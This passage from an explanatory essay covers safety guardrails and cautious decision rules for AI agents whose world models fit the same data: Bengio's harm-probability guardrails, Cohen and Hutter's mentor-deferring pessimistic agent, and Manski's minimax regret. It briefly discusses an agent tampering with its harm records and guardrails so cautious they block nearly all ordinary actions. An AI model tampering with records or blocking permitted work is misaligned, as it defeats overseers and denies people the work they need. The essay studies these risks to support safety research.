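Bengio and colleagues apply this to a pair of theories much like those about the box and the camera. A variable shows whether harm has occurred in one theory and whether harm has been recorded in the other. As long as the recording works, the odds between the theories stay fixed.

If somebody tampers with the recording, the new data will tend to favour the theory about recorded harm. The first successful act of tampering could therefore weaken the theory under which tampering is harmful. A guardrail with a small enough α would keep both theories until then, so it could block that first act even when the evidence does not show which theory is true. This works only if tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm.

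#### A test with exploding gambling machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had a known list of ten features, each present or absent, and its average reward was the number of its features that a hidden list marked as valuable. The agent started with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise an episode lasted up to 25 steps. They ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails:

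- One used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know. It allowed almost no explosions when the permitted risk per action was small, but many when it was 0.1. A risk of 0.1 at every step would add up to about 93% over 25 steps.
- One averaged over the theories. It had no explosions at low permitted risks and frequent ones at higher risks, generally with less reward than the guardrail that knew the truth.
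- The guardrail for dependent data varied greatly with α. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. In between, it performed much like averaging.
- The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the one for dependent data with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold.

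Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gave no guarantee unless α was below about 0.001. In practice, the bound held more often than the theorem required at larger values of α, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

The experiment included some equivalent theories, because different hidden lists could give all ten arms the same rewards. But harm depended only on the reward, so these theories also implied the same risk. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that fit the same data but differ on which actions are harmful.

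#### Later work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps several explanations of its data and gives more weight to those that fit the data and have shorter descriptions. This weighting does not help choose among the plant's three graphs, because each has three variables, two arrows and the same number of probabilities to fill in.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in the same programme, a guardrail that withholds an output if it is predicted to raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with abstaining. This comparison avoids blaming the agent for cold that the neighbour would have suffered anyway. But the predicted risk is an average over theories, so the design loses the protection that came from using the most cautious one.

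In the plant example, the average risk of low flow after lowering the pressure is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The risk without the action is 0.5, so the log-odds rise by only 0.16. If the pressure drives the flow, the true rise is 2.2. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would allow the action at 0.16 but block it at 2.2.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to identify the relevant hazards. They also warn that somebody could engineer the prior or the data collection to steer the system towards harm. If the models are observationally equivalent, checking the system's accuracy would not reveal such manipulation.

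### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

A guardrail only vetoes actions that something else proposes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes caution part of how the agent chooses. The agent selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

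In the panel decision, suppose the agent is 90% sure of the set-point model. With β = 0.8, it considers only that model and writes a 1. With β = 0.95, it must also consider the reading model, so it leaves the panel alone.

Such an agent rarely explores, so it can hand the decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs. It defers if, in that world, the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero, the lowest possible value.

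Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also do better. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Their safety result makes use of observational equivalence. For any event that has never happened, such as an agent writing on the panel, there is a disaster model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models assign the same probability to every record so far, so their relative odds stay fixed and experience can't rule out the disaster model. If β is close enough to 1, the disaster model stays in the agent's set, and the agent avoids the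 event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

The probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's prior and c is the prior odds of the disaster model relative to the true one. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, β must be at least 0.99995 to keep this bound at or below 5%. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. But the method is generally impossible to compute for rich classes of models, and it is only as safe as the mentor.

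Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor act for a period before the agent takes over could raise the true model's probability, which would make the required β less extreme. Equivalent models limit how far that probability can rise. If the mentor never touches the panel and the three graphs started out equally probable, the true graph's probability can't exceed one third.

### Minimax regret and divided choices

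Economists have studied this problem under the name *partial identification*, where the data and credible assumptions narrow an answer to a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that a decision maker need not accept one of several theories that fit the evidence equally well. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler theories are more likely to be true, or that choosing the simplest theory improves decisions.

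For people who have no credible prior, Manski recommends minimising the largest regret. If a planner can give different treatments to different people, this rule divides the population. Let treatments A and B have average outcomes somewhere between L and U, with a separate range for each. If either might be better, the share that should receive B is:

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

Suppose a company runs many plants with the same kind of panel. Writing a 1 on a panel is worth between −1 and 0.4, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Under the worst-case rule, the company would leave every panel alone, and its largest regret would be 0.4 per panel. Using the formula, it would leave 1/1.4, or 71%, of the panels alone and write a 1 on the other 29%, which lowers the largest regret to 0.286 per panel.

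Dividing the choice balances two possible mistakes, and comparing the pressure in the two groups would also produce evidence. But if the number is a reading, the company has knowingly falsified 29% of its gauges, which may be unacceptable regardless of the regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) notes that some but not all minimax-regret rules divide a population under partial identification. It studies rules based on squared regret, which give large mistakes more weight.

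The rule also works with bounds instead of a list of graphs. As calculated earlier from the plant's records, the chance of high pressure is between 0.45 and 0.95 if somebody sets the number to 1, and between 0.05 and 0.55 if somebody sets it to 0. If false readings don't matter and the agent has to write 1 or 0, the largest regret is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 for always writing 1 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for always writing 0. Writing 1 in 90% of hours and 0 in the rest lowers the largest regret to 0.09.

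Manski explains that when evidence is uncertain, regret is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss it causes. Suppose the panel's installer is right nine times out of ten, and the agent writes a 1 only if the installer calls the number a set point. The regret is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 if the number is a set point and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it is a reading. The largest regret under this policy is therefore 0.1, compared with 0.4 for never writing. An averaging agent that started at even odds would also follow this policy, with an expected gain of 0.13. A worst-case agent would reject it, because the policy loses 0.1 on average if the number is a reading.

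Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied minimax regret to climate policy, where several dozen groups run different models and past data have not shown which is best. They treated each credible model as possibly correct and weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

### Actions that work in every remaining model

The rules give different answers about the panel partly because the agent has only two options. Suppose it can also pay an engineer 0.15 to force the pressure high at the pump for the hour. This raises the probability of high pressure from 0.5 to 1, so the option is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 in all three graphs.

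The engineer option beats leaving the panel alone in every model. Decision theorists agree that an agent should discard an option when another is at least as good in every model and better in some. The engineer option also has the best worst case (0.35) and the smallest maximum regret (0.05). An agent that averages over the models would write a 1 instead only if it were more than 96% sure of a set point. Looking for another option can therefore help more than debating which decision rule to use.

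Such options do not always exist. Forcing the pressure up has harmless side effects, since any change in the number reflects the real pressure and any change in the flow gives the neighbour more heat. But an agent that must leave both unchanged cannot act on the pressure at all.

### When caution rules out everything

Requiring safety in every possible model can leave an agent unable to act. For any action nobody has tried, some model fits all the data and predicts disaster. Doing nothing has the same problem, since another model might predict disaster if the agent does nothing at noon tomorrow, and no earlier data can contradict it.

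A cautious agent can ignore such a model only because the model has a low prior probability, so it still needs a prior. Averaging over models uses every probability, but a cautious agent uses the prior only to decide which models to consider, so the exact figures matter less.

The practical danger is drawing that line too far out. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and in the gambling-machine test the most cautious guardrails blocked nearly every action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. This could help, because a model that predicts disaster from an action loses its support as soon as the mentor takes that action safely.

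### Where the prior comes from

The prior alone decides between equivalent models, which is a fair objection to averaging, but the prior need not be arbitrary. If eight out of ten panels of this make are set points, there is good reason to start with a probability of 0.8 that this one is too, which is above the threshold of 0.714. This evidence comes from outside the plant's records, so the fixed-odds result doesn't apply to it.

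If there are several reasonable priors, the agent can check whether they lead to different actions. If they range from 0.75 to 0.9, writing a 1 is the better choice under all of them, so the agent doesn't need to choose among them. If they range from 0.6 to 0.8, the better choice depends on which prior the agent uses, so it has a good reason to ask somebody or pay for a test.

Minimax regret does not need a prior, but it depends heavily on which models are on the list. Adding one far-fetched model with a large loss can reverse the choice, while an agent that averages over the models could give that one a tiny probability. Manski accepts that when each action is best in some possible model, no rule can identify the optimal one, so the most anyone can claim is that the choice is reasonable.

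### When the true model is missing

All of these rules can fail if the true model isn't among those the agent considers. Suppose the number is a set point, but writing it by software instead of dialling it by hand triggers a safety shutdown. If everybody has always dialled it by hand, this model fits the records perfectly. An agent that considers only the original three graphs will not account for the shutdown, whether it averages, maximises its worst case or minimises regret. Manski says decision theory does not attempt to deal with alternatives nobody has thought of.

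More data can even make the agent confident of something false. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. If, for instance, the agent considers only two theories, that heads comes up 60% of the time or 40%, then each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle, and the agent becomes almost certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often. If the two theories were observationally equivalent, the data would leave the odds unchanged.

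If the observations are independent and the true theory is missing, the posterior can instead settle on whichever theories predict the data best. Those theories may still be wrong about the effects of an action. The original set-point model predicts the plant's records exactly as well as the model with the shutdown, but it is wrong about what happens when the agent writes a 1.

Cohen and Hutter reduce this risk by letting their agent consider every world model that a computer could simulate, but this also makes the agent impossible to run in full. A practical agent considers fewer models, so it may need a simpler safeguard, such as asking a person before it does something for the first time. The person can prevent the shutdown without knowing about it, just by dialing in the number by hand as they always have.
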